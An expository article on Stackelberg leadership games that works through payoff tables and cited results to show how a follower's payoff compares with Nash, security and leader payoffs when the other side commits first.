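# How followers fare when the other side commits first in mixed-motive games

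## What do leading, following and surplus mean when interests partly align?

A leadership game is a model of two parties who choose in turn. The leader commits himself to a course of action and cannot take it back. The follower sees his choice and then picks whatever suits her best. Economists often call this a Stackelberg game. A firm that builds a large plant before its rival enters the market is a leader in this sense, and so is a house buyer who makes one final offer and walks away if the seller declines. Theorists have mostly studied how the leader should commit and how much he gains by it. Depending on the game, the follower may do worse or better than if both had chosen at the same time, and she may even do better than the leader.

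The model comes from the economics of markets with two sellers. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot described two firms that set their output at the same time, and in 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg let one of them go first. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) applied the idea of commitment to bargaining, threats and war.

### Games, best replies and equilibria

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) defines a game as a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function that gives every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, and it need not be money.

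A best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other does. In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's choice before choosing, so each has to reply to a guess. At a Nash equilibrium, the guesses are right and each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains why economists predict Nash equilibria. If everyone expected some other outcome, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all go on believing in it. This reasoning gives a firm prediction when a game has one equilibrium, but many games have several, and it does not tell us which to expect.

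A strategy can be pure, meaning a single action, or mixed, meaning a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time is a mixed strategy that opponents cannot exploit even if they know it.

### What commitment adds

The leadership game keeps the payoffs of the simultaneous game and changes only what each player knows and when. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) says that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see the commitment before she moves. He illustrates the effect with a small game in which the leader chooses the row and the follower chooses the column. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

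| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose simultaneously, the leader plays Up, because Up pays him one unit more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so she plays Left and each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down, the follower's best reply is Right, and he gets 2 while she still gets 1. Merely announcing Down would achieve nothing, because she knows he would always want to switch back to Up.

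He can do better still with a mixed strategy. If he commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is still slightly better for the follower than Left, and the leader's expected payoff is 2.49. As the probabilities approach one half each, his payoff approaches 2.5. At exactly one half she is indifferent between Left and Right, and theorists usually assume that she then picks what the leader prefers. That assumption matters little here, because a tiny shift towards Down would make Right strictly better for her. It matters more that she sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If she saw the outcome, the leader would in effect be committing to a pure strategy, and he could not get more than 2.

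Conitzer focuses on the leader, but the follower's payoff also changes. She gets 1 in the simultaneous game, 1 when the leader commits to Down, and only 0.5 when he commits to the even mixture. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that, with a single follower, a leader who can commit to mixed strategies is essentially safe from loss. Conitzer's example shows that the follower has no matching guarantee.

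People commit by making it difficult or impossible to change course. The Royal Swedish Academy's examples include a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops and a politician who makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Software that follows a fixed rule, open to inspection, is close to being committed from the start, which is one reason to expect AI systems in the leader's role. Schelling treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move, and he stresses that it does not win the game by itself. The second player still makes her own decision, and the leader can only change the decision she faces.

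In the basic model, the leader's commitment is also unconditional. It fixes what he will do, whereas a threat or promise fixes how he will respond to what the follower does.

### Between common interest and pure conflict

How much this matters to the follower depends on how far the two players want the same things. Schelling suggests plotting each outcome of a game as a point on a diagram, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes down, so whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. In a game of pure common interest, they lie on a line that slopes up. He calls every other game a mixed-motive game, in which the players agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes and disagree on at least one other pair. "Mixed" describes each player's relation to the other, as both partner and rival, and each may still be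 clear about what they want.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where interests are entirely opposed, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts the leader, as Conitzer notes, so it neither hurts nor helps the follower. In a game of pure common interest, the leader aims for the outcome that both players like best. Only between these extremes can the players gain something jointly and still disagree about who should get it.

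### The battle of the sexes

The standard small example of a mixed-motive game is the battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together. One prefers the boxing match and the other the ballet, but each would rather go to their less preferred event together than to either event alone. In this example, the boxing fan is the leader.

| | Follower: boxing | Follower: ballet |
|---|---|---|
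| **Leader: boxing** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader: ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both prefer either joint evening to missing each other, and they disagree about which joint evening is better, so the game meets Schelling's definition.

With simultaneous choice there are three Nash equilibria, in which both go to boxing, both go to the ballet, or both randomise. If the leader chooses boxing with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from boxing and 2(1 − *p*) from the ballet. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires *p* = 2/3. By the same reasoning, she must choose the ballet with probability 2/3. When both randomise, they meet with probability 4/9 and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 either would get from giving way.

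The leader can commit by buying a nonrefundable ticket for the boxing and showing it to her. She then gets 1 if she joins him and 0 if she goes to the ballet alone, so she joins him and he gets 2. No mixed strategy would give him more, because 2 is his highest payoff in the game.

The leader's ticket has to bind him, and Schelling points out that a commitment backed by a penalty works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the leader could still switch from the boxing to the ballet on the night for a fee. If the follower went to the ballet regardless, he would get 0 by staying at the boxing and 1 minus the fee by joining her. If the fee were below 1, he would switch, and a follower who knew this could go to the ballet and expect him to turn up. The follower must also be free to respond to the leader's commitment. If both buy tickets for their favourite event before hearing from each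 other, both get 0. The Royal Swedish Academy similarly warns that irreversible and incompatible commitments in bargaining can end in harmful disagreement.

Whether leadership helps the follower depends on what would have happened without a leader, which the payoffs alone do not settle. Her payoff of 1 is better than the 2/3 she would expect if both randomised, but worse than the 2 she would get if both went to the ballet. If the pair would have gone to the boxing anyway, leadership changes nothing for her. When a couple usually goes to the ballet, a leader who buys a boxing ticket leaves the follower worse off. Two people with no habit and no way to talk may instead randomise. The Royal Swedish Academy, discussing a related game between two countries that may mobilise their armies, considers the randomised equilibrium more plausible when the players share no principle for coordinating. On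 that view, a follower without such a principle gains from being led.

### Four benchmarks for the follower

Because "helped or hurt" is always relative to something, it is useful to fix the comparisons in advance. There are four that matter here.

The main benchmark for the follower's payoff is her Nash payoff, which is what she gets in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Comparing the two isolates the effect of letting one side commit first, but if there are several equilibria, one has to specify which is used. Her payoff can also be compared with the leader's, to see who does better. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) makes both comparisons.

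Another benchmark is the payoff the follower would get if she led, which helps determine whether she would want to swap roles. In a symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, this payoff equals the leader's, but in general it does not.

The last quantity is the follower's security payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the other player does. In the battle of the sexes, she secures 2/3 by choosing boxing with probability 2/3 and the ballet with probability 1/3, which gives her the same expected payoff wherever the leader goes. A follower who sees a commitment and gives a best reply never gets less than her security payoff, because she can still play the strategy that guarantees it.

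| | Battle of the sexes | Conitzer's game, even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| What the follower gets | 1 | 0.5 |
| Her Nash payoff | 2/3, 1 or 2 | 1 |
| The leader's payoff | 2 | 2.5 |
| Her payoff if she led | 2 | 1 |
| Her security payoff | 2/3 | 0.5 |

The second column is harsher for the follower because the leader's mixture holds her to her security payoff. The leader gets 2.5, but she would get only 1 if she led, because his best reply is Up whatever she commits to.

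### A gain in payoff and a share of the surplus

None of these comparisons tells us how the players divide what they gain together. For that we need the surplus, the joint payoff above some stated baseline. The follower's share is her own gain over the baseline divided by the gain of both players:

share = (her payoff − her baseline) ÷ (joint payoff − joint baseline)

In the battle of the sexes, when the leader commits first, the joint payoff rises from 4/3 in the randomised equilibrium to 3, a surplus of 5/3. The follower's payoff rises by half, from 2/3 to 1, but her gain of 1/3 is only a fifth of the surplus. The leader gets the other four fifths.

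The gap can be much wider. One of Schelling's examples has a seller who will accept any price above 10 for a house and a buyer willing to pay up to 25. A sale creates a surplus of 15 relative to no deal, where neither gains anything. If the buyer can commit to a single final offer of 11, the seller's best reply is to accept. She gains 1, which is one fifteenth of the surplus, or just under 7%.

In the extreme case, the follower gets none of the surplus. Myerson describes two players who each decide whether to claim an asset worth, say, 99 to whoever gets it. If both claim it, they fight and each lose 1. A player who defers gets 0. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each has an expected payoff of 0. If one player can commit first to claiming the asset, the other defers, so the leader gets the whole surplus of 99 and the follower gets 0, which is no worse than her expected payoff in that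 equilibrium.

A player's share of the surplus can be negative. In Conitzer's game, the leader's commitment to the even mixture raises the joint payoff from 2 at the Nash equilibrium to 3, a surplus of 1. The leader gains 1.5, which is the whole surplus plus the 0.5 that the follower loses.

Shares are less robust than gains, partly because they depend on the baseline. In the battle of the sexes, the follower's share is a third instead of a fifth if we measure from an evening apart, where both get 0. If we measure from the evening at the ballet, there is no surplus to share, because the joint payoff is 3 either way and leadership has only moved one unit from her to him.

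The second is that computing a share means adding two people's payoffs, which makes sense only if both use the same unit. Multiplying all the follower's payoffs in the battle of the sexes by ten doesn't change either player's choices, and she still prefers being led to randomising, but her share of the surplus over the randomised equilibrium rises from one fifth to five sevenths. Comparing her payoff with the leader's also requires a common unit, while comparing it with her own Nash payoff, her security payoff or what she would get by leading does not. The problem is smaller where both sides count their gains in money, as the buyer and seller of the house do.

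## When is the power to commit sure not to hurt the leader?

It seems that committing cannot hurt a leader who is free to choose his own commitment. He can commit to his strategy from a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to it, so if she plays that strategy, he gets his Nash payoff, and he may be able to do better with a different commitment.

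This argument is nearly right, but the follower may not stick to her strategy. In a mixed equilibrium she is indifferent between several actions, so once the leader has committed, she has no reason to choose among them in the proportions he was counting on. Von Stengel and Zamir show that with one follower the leader can avoid this problem if his strategies form a convex set, as mixed strategies do. If he can commit only to pure strategies, or if he faces two or more followers, committing can leave him worse off.

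### The inspection game

An inspector decides whether to inspect, and an inspectee decides whether to comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector is the leader, and his payoff comes first.

| | Inspectee: comply | Inspectee: cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector: don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspector: inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

With simultaneous choice, he prefers to inspect only if she cheats, and she prefers to cheat only if he does not inspect, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies and both must randomise. If he inspects with probability *p*, she gets 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* from cheating and 0 from complying, so she is indifferent when *p* = 1/10. If she cheats with probability *q*, he gets −(1 − *q*) − 6*q* from inspecting and −10*q* from not inspecting, so he is indifferent when *q* = 1/5. His Nash payoff is −2 and hers is 0.

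If the inspector commits to his Nash strategy of inspecting one time in ten, the inspectee gets 0 whether she complies or cheats. If she complies, his only loss is from the occasional inspection, and he gets −1/10. If she cheats, he gets −9.6. His Nash payoff of −2 is the average of these two payoffs, weighted four fifths and one fifth. A leader who commits to his Nash strategy therefore ends up far below his Nash payoff if the follower cheats, even though cheating is a rational reply.

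He can fix this by inspecting slightly more often. At a rate of 11%, cheating gives her −1 and complying still gives her 0, so she complies and he gets −0.11. At 10.1%, he gets −0.101. He can get as close to −0.1 as he likes without relying on her goodwill.

This also determines what she does when the inspection rate is exactly one in ten. If she cheated there with positive probability, the inspector would prefer a rate slightly above one in ten. But he could always do better with a rate still closer to one in ten, so he would have no best commitment and there would be no equilibrium. In the only equilibrium of the leadership game, she complies when she is indifferent, and he gets −1/10. The usual assumption about ties therefore follows from equilibrium here. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* adopts it because the optimal commitment is otherwise not well defined.

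The inspector inspects exactly as often as he did in the simultaneous game, so his whole gain comes from the change in her behaviour. In the simultaneous game she could not comply all the time, because he would then be tempted to save the cost of inspecting. Commitment removes that temptation. The same thing happens in many games between a defender and an attacker. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) describes a result that, under a minor assumption, the defender's best commitment in such security games is also one of his Nash strategies, so any gain from committing comes from a more favourable reply by the attacker.

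As for the inspectee, she gets 0 with or without a leader.

### Why convexity matters

A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The set {inspect, don't inspect} is not convex, because it contains nothing between its two members. Allowing mixed strategies makes the strategy set convex, because a mixture of two mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy. With two actions the set of mixed strategies is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle. Some games have convex strategy sets without randomising, such as a game in which a firm can produce any quantity between zero and its capacity.

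Convexity gives the leader room for the small adjustment that the inspector made. Say the follower is indifferent between actions A and B at commitment *x*, and the leader wants her to choose A. Say also that at some other commitment *y*, A is strictly her best action. The leader can then commit to the mixture (1 − ε)*x* + ε*y*, where ε is a small positive number. Expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so her advantage from choosing A over B is

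(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (her advantage from A at *y*),

which is positive. She now strictly prefers A, and the change costs the leader at most ε times the spread of his payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir call a reply that the leader can bring about in this way inducible.

The method requires a commitment *y* at which A is strictly best, and occasionally none exists. In the next game, the leader wants the follower to answer Up with Right.

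| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If he commits to Up, she is indifferent, but if he puts any weight on Down, she strictly prefers Left. No adjustment helps him, so his payoff depends on how she breaks the tie. It can be 1 or 3, or anything in between if she randomises.

### The range of leader payoffs

For the general case, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's equilibrium payoffs always form an interval [L, H]. In equilibrium, the follower must give a best reply to every commitment the leader could make, including those the leader does not make.

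Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, give formulas for both ends. For each follower action *j*, let *X*(*j*) be the set of commitments to which *j* is a best reply, and let *a*(*x*, *j*) be the leader's payoff when he commits to *x* and she plays *j*. Then

H = the maximum of *a*(*x*, *j*) over all *j* and all *x* in *X*(*j*).

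To find H, the leader takes each of the follower's actions in turn, finds his best commitment that makes the action a best reply, and picks the highest resulting payoff. In the inspection game, she complies at any inspection rate of 1/10 or more, and his best payoff is then −1/10. She cheats at any rate of 1/10 or less, and his best payoff is then −9.6. So H is −1/10. Conitzer describes a fast algorithm that works in the same way, solving one linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) for each follower action. No comparably fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

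The formula for L is the same except in two ways. It leaves out actions that are weakly dominated for the follower, such as Right in the last game, because the leader cannot induce them. If two of the follower's actions always give her the same payoff, it assumes that she chooses the one worse for the leader. In the last game, L is 1 and H is 3.

Exact coincidences of this kind have probability zero if the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Theorists call games without them generic. In a generic game, L equals H, so the leader has a single equilibrium payoff.

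The main theorem compares this interval with the leader's payoffs in the simultaneous game. H is at least as high as all his Nash payoffs, and L is at least as high as some Nash payoff. In a generic game, together these guarantee that leading is at least as good for him as every Nash equilibrium. In other games the guarantee is weaker. In the last game, for example, players who would have played Up and Right, giving the leader 3, might play Up and Left once he commits, giving him 1. That is no lower than his worst Nash payoff, but it is lower than the 3 he would have received without committing.

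### Correlated equilibrium

The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. His definition uses a mediator, who draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying when the other obeys. In the battle of the sexes, the players are in a correlated equilibrium if the mediator flips a fair coin to decide whether to send them both to the boxing or both to the ballet. Each player's expected payoff is then 1.5, and no Nash equilibrium gives both of them that much.

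With one follower, the power to commit is worth at least as much to the leader as a mediator who can coordinate both sides. When the mediator tells the follower to play *j*, she can work out the probabilities of the leader's actions, *x*(*j*). She is willing to obey, so *j* must be a best reply to *x*(*j*). The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is the average, over the instructions she might receive, of his payoff from playing *x*(*j*) against *j*. For at least one instruction, his payoff is no lower than this average. He can commit to the corresponding *x*(*j*), and if she settles any tie in his favour, he does at least as well as under the mediator.

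If the coin assigns the follower to the boxing, the follower knows that the leader will be there too. The leader gets 2 when both go to the boxing and 1 when both go to the ballet, so he averages 1.5 with the coin. If he commits to the boxing instead, he gets 2.

Nash equilibria are the special case in which the mediator draws the two actions independently, so the proof covers them too. The proof relies only on the follower's willingness to obey, because commitment prevents the leader from disobeying.

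### A best commitment on a knife edge

The guarantee covers the leader's payoff when the follower's replies are exactly optimal, and is a weaker guide to how safe his best commitment is in practice. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost every game the leader's best commitment is unique. Either it is pure and the follower has only one best reply, or it is mixed and she has another best reply that would leave him worse off.

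The inspection game shows why. At any rate above 1/10 the inspector can save money by inspecting less, so he keeps lowering the rate until the other player is just about to cheat. An optimal mixture lies on the border between two of her replies, and his payoff drops across that border, here by 9.5. Bulinski and colleagues also show that tiny drops are unusual. If the leader's payoffs are drawn evenly from a wide range, the chance that his best commitment is mixed and the drop is smaller than a given amount is at most roughly proportional to that amount divided by the width of the range.

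So a leader who doubts that the follower calculates perfectly should stay back from the border. The inspector loses little by doing this. At an inspection rate of 20%, the inspectee gets 10 less from cheating than from complying, which even a careless inspectee should notice, and the inspector gets −0.2. In other games, a wide margin could remove most of the leader's gain from committing.

### Commitment to pure strategies

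In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails. The leader wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the follower's payoffs are the reverse. In the only Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, both players randomise evenly and each expects 0. If the leader can commit only to a pure strategy, the follower sees the choice and picks the opposite, so the leader loses 1. If the leader could commit to an even mixture, the leader would expect 0, as in the simultaneous game.

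*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) includes a similar case from computer network security. A defender openly commits to one of two sensor placements, and the attacker chooses his route in response. The other placement would have been better against that route, but the defender has committed and can't switch. The paper also proves that a defender who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in a mixed Nash equilibrium, provided the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor.

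Pure commitments are not always harmful. The inspector would get −1 by committing to inspect every time, which is better than −2. Pure commitments are also safe when the simultaneous game has a pure Nash equilibrium in which the follower's reply is strictly best, because the argument at the start of this section then applies unchanged. Outside degenerate cases, however, a pure commitment cannot both be the best commitment available and beat every Nash payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that if the leader's best commitment is pure, then it and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise he would have a better answer to her reply, and he could gain by shifting a little probability towards that answer without changing what she does.

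A similar link between commitment and randomness appears in communication games, where an informed sender tries to influence a receiver. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2025) show that in generic games with finitely many actions and states, the sender gains nothing from committing to a reporting rule if and only if some optimal rule involves no randomness. For example, a school that values being able to commit to a grading policy must prefer one that grades unfairly.

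### More than one follower

Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, because the followers play a game among themselves and the leader's commitment can change which equilibrium of that game they reach.

Suppose the leader hides at one of two sites, and two followers each choose a site to search. If both search his site, they catch him, and he loses 5, which they split. Otherwise everyone gets 0.

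The simultaneous game has an equilibrium in which all three players randomise evenly. The probability that both followers search the right site is then 1/4, so the leader's expected payoff is −5/4. No Nash equilibrium is worse for him, because he can always hide at the site where they are less likely to catch him, and if they randomise independently, that probability is at most 1/4.

Suppose he commits to hiding at each site with probability 1/2, which is his strategy in that equilibrium. The followers no longer need to be unpredictable, because he cannot react to what they do. They can both go to the first site every time. Neither gains by going elsewhere alone, and they catch him half the time, so his expected payoff is −5/2. If he commits to any other probabilities, they can both go to the likelier site, and he does worse. The leadership game therefore has an equilibrium in which he loses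 twice as much as in his worst Nash equilibrium.

Before the leader committed, the followers would have needed a private channel to fare this well, so that they could toss a coin in secret and go to the same site together. Now that he has committed, they don't need secrecy.

The leader can still get away in this game if he commits to the first site and each follower expects the other to search the second, because neither follower can then gain by switching alone. But he cannot make them expect this, and his Nash strategy no longer protects him.

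Having several followers also makes it hard to work out the best commitment. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* covers games in which each player chooses one resource, such as a road or a server, whose cost depends on how many others choose it. When followers break ties in the leader's favour, no efficient algorithm can in general find a commitment within a polynomial factor of the best one, unless P = NP. The problem becomes easy if everyone can use the same resources and costs behave regularly.

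### How much the leader can gain

A leader who is sure not to lose from the power to commit may still gain nothing from it. This happens in zero-sum games, and Leonardos and Melolidakis extend the result to a somewhat larger class in which a player who helps himself by changing strategy never helps the other. Hancart (2025) shows in *The (No) Value of Commitment* that a principal who sets terms for an agent gains nothing from commitment if the agent has finitely many strategies and the principal's value changes continuously with the terms. The inspection game lacks this continuity because the inspector's payoff jumps when the inspection rate passes 1/10.

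Leonardos and Melolidakis show that if both players use all their actions in a Nash equilibrium of a non-degenerate game, a player can do strictly better by leading, unless his equilibrium strategy also guarantees him the highest payoff he can secure against any opponent. The inspector can therefore gain by leading, because he secures his highest guaranteed payoff, −6, by always inspecting, which is not his equilibrium strategy.

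*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the leader's gain by dividing his payoff with commitment by his payoff without it. In the game from Conitzer, the leader gets 1 without commitment, 2 with pure commitment and 2.5 with mixed commitment, so the value of pure commitment is 2 and that of mixed commitment is 2.5.

The ratio can be much larger in familiar games. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 dollars for the same lost item. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 dollars more and the higher claimant 2 less. Each has a reason to undercut the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. A leader who commits to claiming 100 gets 97, because the follower's best reply is 99. He can do better still by randomising. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that his best commitment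 comes very close to the best joint outcome, and that the follower then gets as much as he does.

For some classes of game, there is an exact limit on how much commitment can help the leader. Letchford considers drivers who each choose a route through a network, where the cost of each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. With *n* drivers, one of whom can commit, commitment can reduce the leader's cost by a factor of up to *n*. The other drivers can multiply the cost of the route he would take if he were alone by at most *n*, and no commitment can bring his cost below what it would be if he were alone.

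With two drivers, the leader can gain by committing to a small detour. In one of Letchford's networks, the leader's direct route ends on a road that the follower also wants to use, and sharing it costs each of them 2 instead of 1. The follower has another route that costs her only slightly more. The leader commits to a detour along a low-cost road that the follower would need to reach the shared one, and the extra traffic is just enough to make her take her other route. If the low-cost roads cost 0.1 per driver, the leader's cost falls from 2.1 to 1.2, while the follower's rises from 4.1 to 4.15.

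In general there is no upper limit, even with two players and two actions each. Letchford proves this with a family of games that includes the following one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower plays, so without commitment the players end up at Up and Left, and the leader gets 0.01. If he commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much. Replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

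Such ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all the leader's payoffs would change nobody's behaviour, but it would lower the ratio from 99 to just under 2. The difference between his two payoffs would stay at 0.98.

The size of the leader's gain also does not show what happens to the follower. She gets 1 whether or not he commits to Down, so his gain from that commitment does not hurt her. Committing to an even mixture would raise his payoff only from 0.99 to 0.995, but it would cut hers to 0.5, as in Conitzer's game.

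## How far can leadership raise or lower the follower's payoff?

In Conitzer's game, the leader's even mixture holds the follower to her security payoff, and no commitment can push a follower who gives a best reply below that level. Depending on the game, the leader's best commitment may leave the follower worse off than at a Nash equilibrium, better off, or even better off than the leader.

### The floor under the follower

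Write *b*(*x*, *y*) for the follower's expected payoff when the leader commits to the mixed strategy *x* and she plays *y*. To find her security payoff, we look up the worst *x* for each *y* and then pick the *y* that does best on this test. In the leadership game she sees *x* first, so she gets the maximum of *b*(*x*, *y*) over *y*. The leader can make this maximum small, but not smaller than its lowest value over all *x*. Therefore

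her payoff ≥ min over *x* of max over *y* of *b*(*x*, *y*) = max over *y* of min over *x* of *b*(*x*, *y*) = her security payoff.

The equality in the middle is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for zero-sum games. It also applies to other games here because the formula doesn't include the leader's payoffs. The formula would be the same if the leader only wanted to keep the follower's payoff down, which would make the game zero-sum. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that the bound holds in every two-player game with finitely many actions.

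The follower can always guarantee her security payoff by playing safe, so that bound does not need the theorem. The theorem adds that no higher floor exists, because in every game some commitment by the leader holds her to exactly that payoff. Often her only protection is that the leader does better with a different commitment. In the battle of the sexes, for example, he could hold her to 2/3 by going to the boxing with probability 2/3. He would then get at most 4/3, so he commits to the boxing outright instead, and she gets 1.

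The follower gets at least her security payoff both when she follows and at a Nash equilibrium, because she gives a best reply in each case. Leadership can therefore lower her payoff by at most the difference between her Nash payoff and her security payoff. If the two are equal, it cannot lower her payoff. This is true of the traveller's dilemma, where a traveller who claims 2 is guaranteed at least 2, which is also the only Nash payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that the leader's best commitment in this game is to claim 100, 99 or 97 with probability one third each. The follower replies with 99, and each player's expected payoff is 98⅓.

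### One game with every outcome

Von Stengel and Zamir use the following symmetric game, with three actions per player, to show that little else holds in general. The Nash payoffs are (2, 2). With commitment, the leader gets 5/2 and the follower gets 3 − *d*/2. Changing *d* affects neither the follower's best replies nor the leader's best commitment.

| | Follower: High | Follower: Middle | Follower: Low |
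|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader: High** | 3 − *d*, 3 − *d* | 1, 5 − *d* | 0, 4 − *d* |
| **Leader: Middle** | 5 − *d*, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Leader: Low** | 4 − *d*, 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player who chooses High lowers the other player's payoff by *d*, whatever the other does, so the loss gives the other player no reason to act differently.

When the players choose simultaneously, Middle is always better than High, so neither chooses High. With High ruled out, Low is always better than Middle. Both players choose Low, and each gets 2.

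A leader can do better by getting the follower to play Middle. She prefers Middle to Low by 1 if he plays High, and Low to Middle by 1 otherwise, so he has to play High at least half the time. Against Middle, High gives him his lowest payoff and Low his highest, so he plays each half the time. His payoff is (1 + 4)/2 = 5/2. If she replied with Low, he could get at most 2, so this is his best commitment for every value of *d*. Her payoff is ((5 − *d*) + 1)/2 = 3 − *d*/2.

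| *d* | Follower's payoff | Compared with the leader's 5/2 and her Nash payoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | better than the leader |
| 1 | 5/2 | equal to the leader |
| 2 | 2 | equal to her Nash payoff |
| 3 | 3/2 | worse than her Nash payoff |

There is no general limit on how far leadership can raise or lower the follower's payoff. Her Nash payoff is 2 for every value of *d*. As follower, she gets −2 if *d* is 10 and 8 if *d* is −10, in which case High benefits the other player. At *d* = 3 she gets her security payoff, which she could also guarantee by tossing a coin between Middle and Low. When *d* is between 1 and 2, her payoff is between her Nash payoff and the leader's payoff. Von Stengel shows that this cannot happen in a certain class of symmetric duopoly games.

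Someone watching this game could not tell whether leadership helped or hurt the follower, because the players' choices and the leader's payoff are the same at *d* = 0 and *d* = 3.

Nor is it enough to know the best replies and Nash payoffs of both players. Leonardos and Melolidakis give an example.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 3 | 10, 1 |
| **Down** | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Up and Left, where both players get 3. The leader's best commitment is to play Up with probability 1/3, and the follower replies with Right. The leader then gets 9⅓ and the follower gets 6⅓, more than twice her Nash payoff. If we subtract 8 from the leader's payoffs in the right-hand column, his best replies and the equilibrium stay the same, but he no longer has a reason to want the follower to play Right. He therefore commits to Up, and the follower gets 3 again.

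### What the follower keeps

A leader who is only trying to help himself often leaves the follower with little. As in the inspection game, he shifts probability in the direction that helps him until she is about to change her reply. Bulinski and colleagues' theorem implies that almost every optimal mixture lies at such a point, where two of her replies are equally good, so she gets no more than her next-best reply would give her.

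*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) plots the leader's payoff in Conitzer's game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs. While he plays Up with a probability *p* below 1/2, he gets 3 + *p* and the follower gets 1 − *p*, so raising *p* increases his payoff and reduces hers by the same amount. As *p* approaches 1/2, his payoff approaches 3.5 and hers approaches 0.5. Just above 1/2, she switches to her other action and his payoff drops to about 1.5. The switch punishes him severely, but she has no reason to make it at a lower *p*.

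In the three-action game, the follower's next-best reply at the even mixture is Low, which gives her an expected payoff of ((4 − *d*) + 2)/2, again 3 − *d*/2. A high *d* hurts her because it lowers her payoffs from Low and Middle by the same amount.

What people get from a negotiated deal often depends on what they could get without it. The same is true for the follower in a leadership game, but there the leader can also change what her alternative is worth. In Conitzer's game, the follower's alternative to Right is Left, which gives her a payoff of 1 if the leader plays Up and 0 if he plays Down. If he mixes Up and Down evenly, Left gives her only 0.5, half of what it gave her at the Nash equilibrium.

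For nondegenerate games with two actions per player, Leonardos and Melolidakis show that the follower gets less than her Nash payoff exactly when three conditions hold. First, one of the leader's actions is worse for him than the other whatever she does, as Down is in Conitzer's game. Second, he can mix his actions so that she is indifferent between hers and he gets more than his Nash payoff. Third, her security payoff is below her Nash payoff. If any of these fails, she gets at least as much as in some Nash equilibrium. They leave the question open for larger games.

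### The quality game

The follower can also gain from leadership and then lose the whole gain when the leader refines his commitment. In the quality game, the leader is a provider who chooses between high and low quality, and the follower is a customer who decides whether to buy.

| | Customer: buy | Customer: don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider: high quality** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Provider: low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

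Low quality saves the provider 1 whether or not the customer buys. When they choose simultaneously, she expects low quality and doesn't buy, so each gets 1. Each would get 2 if she bought high quality.

If the provider can commit only to a pure strategy, he commits to high quality. The customer then buys, and each player's payoff rises from the Nash payoff of 1 to 2.

Now suppose he commits to high quality with probability *p*, and she sees *p* but not the quality of the item. Buying gives her 2*p* and not buying gives her 1, so she buys as long as *p* is at least 1/2. His payoff when she buys is 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*, which rises as *p* falls. He therefore chooses *p* = 1/2 and gets 5/2. She gets 1, the same as when there was no leader.

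| | Provider | Customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pure commitment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixed commitment | 5/2 | 1 | 7/2 |

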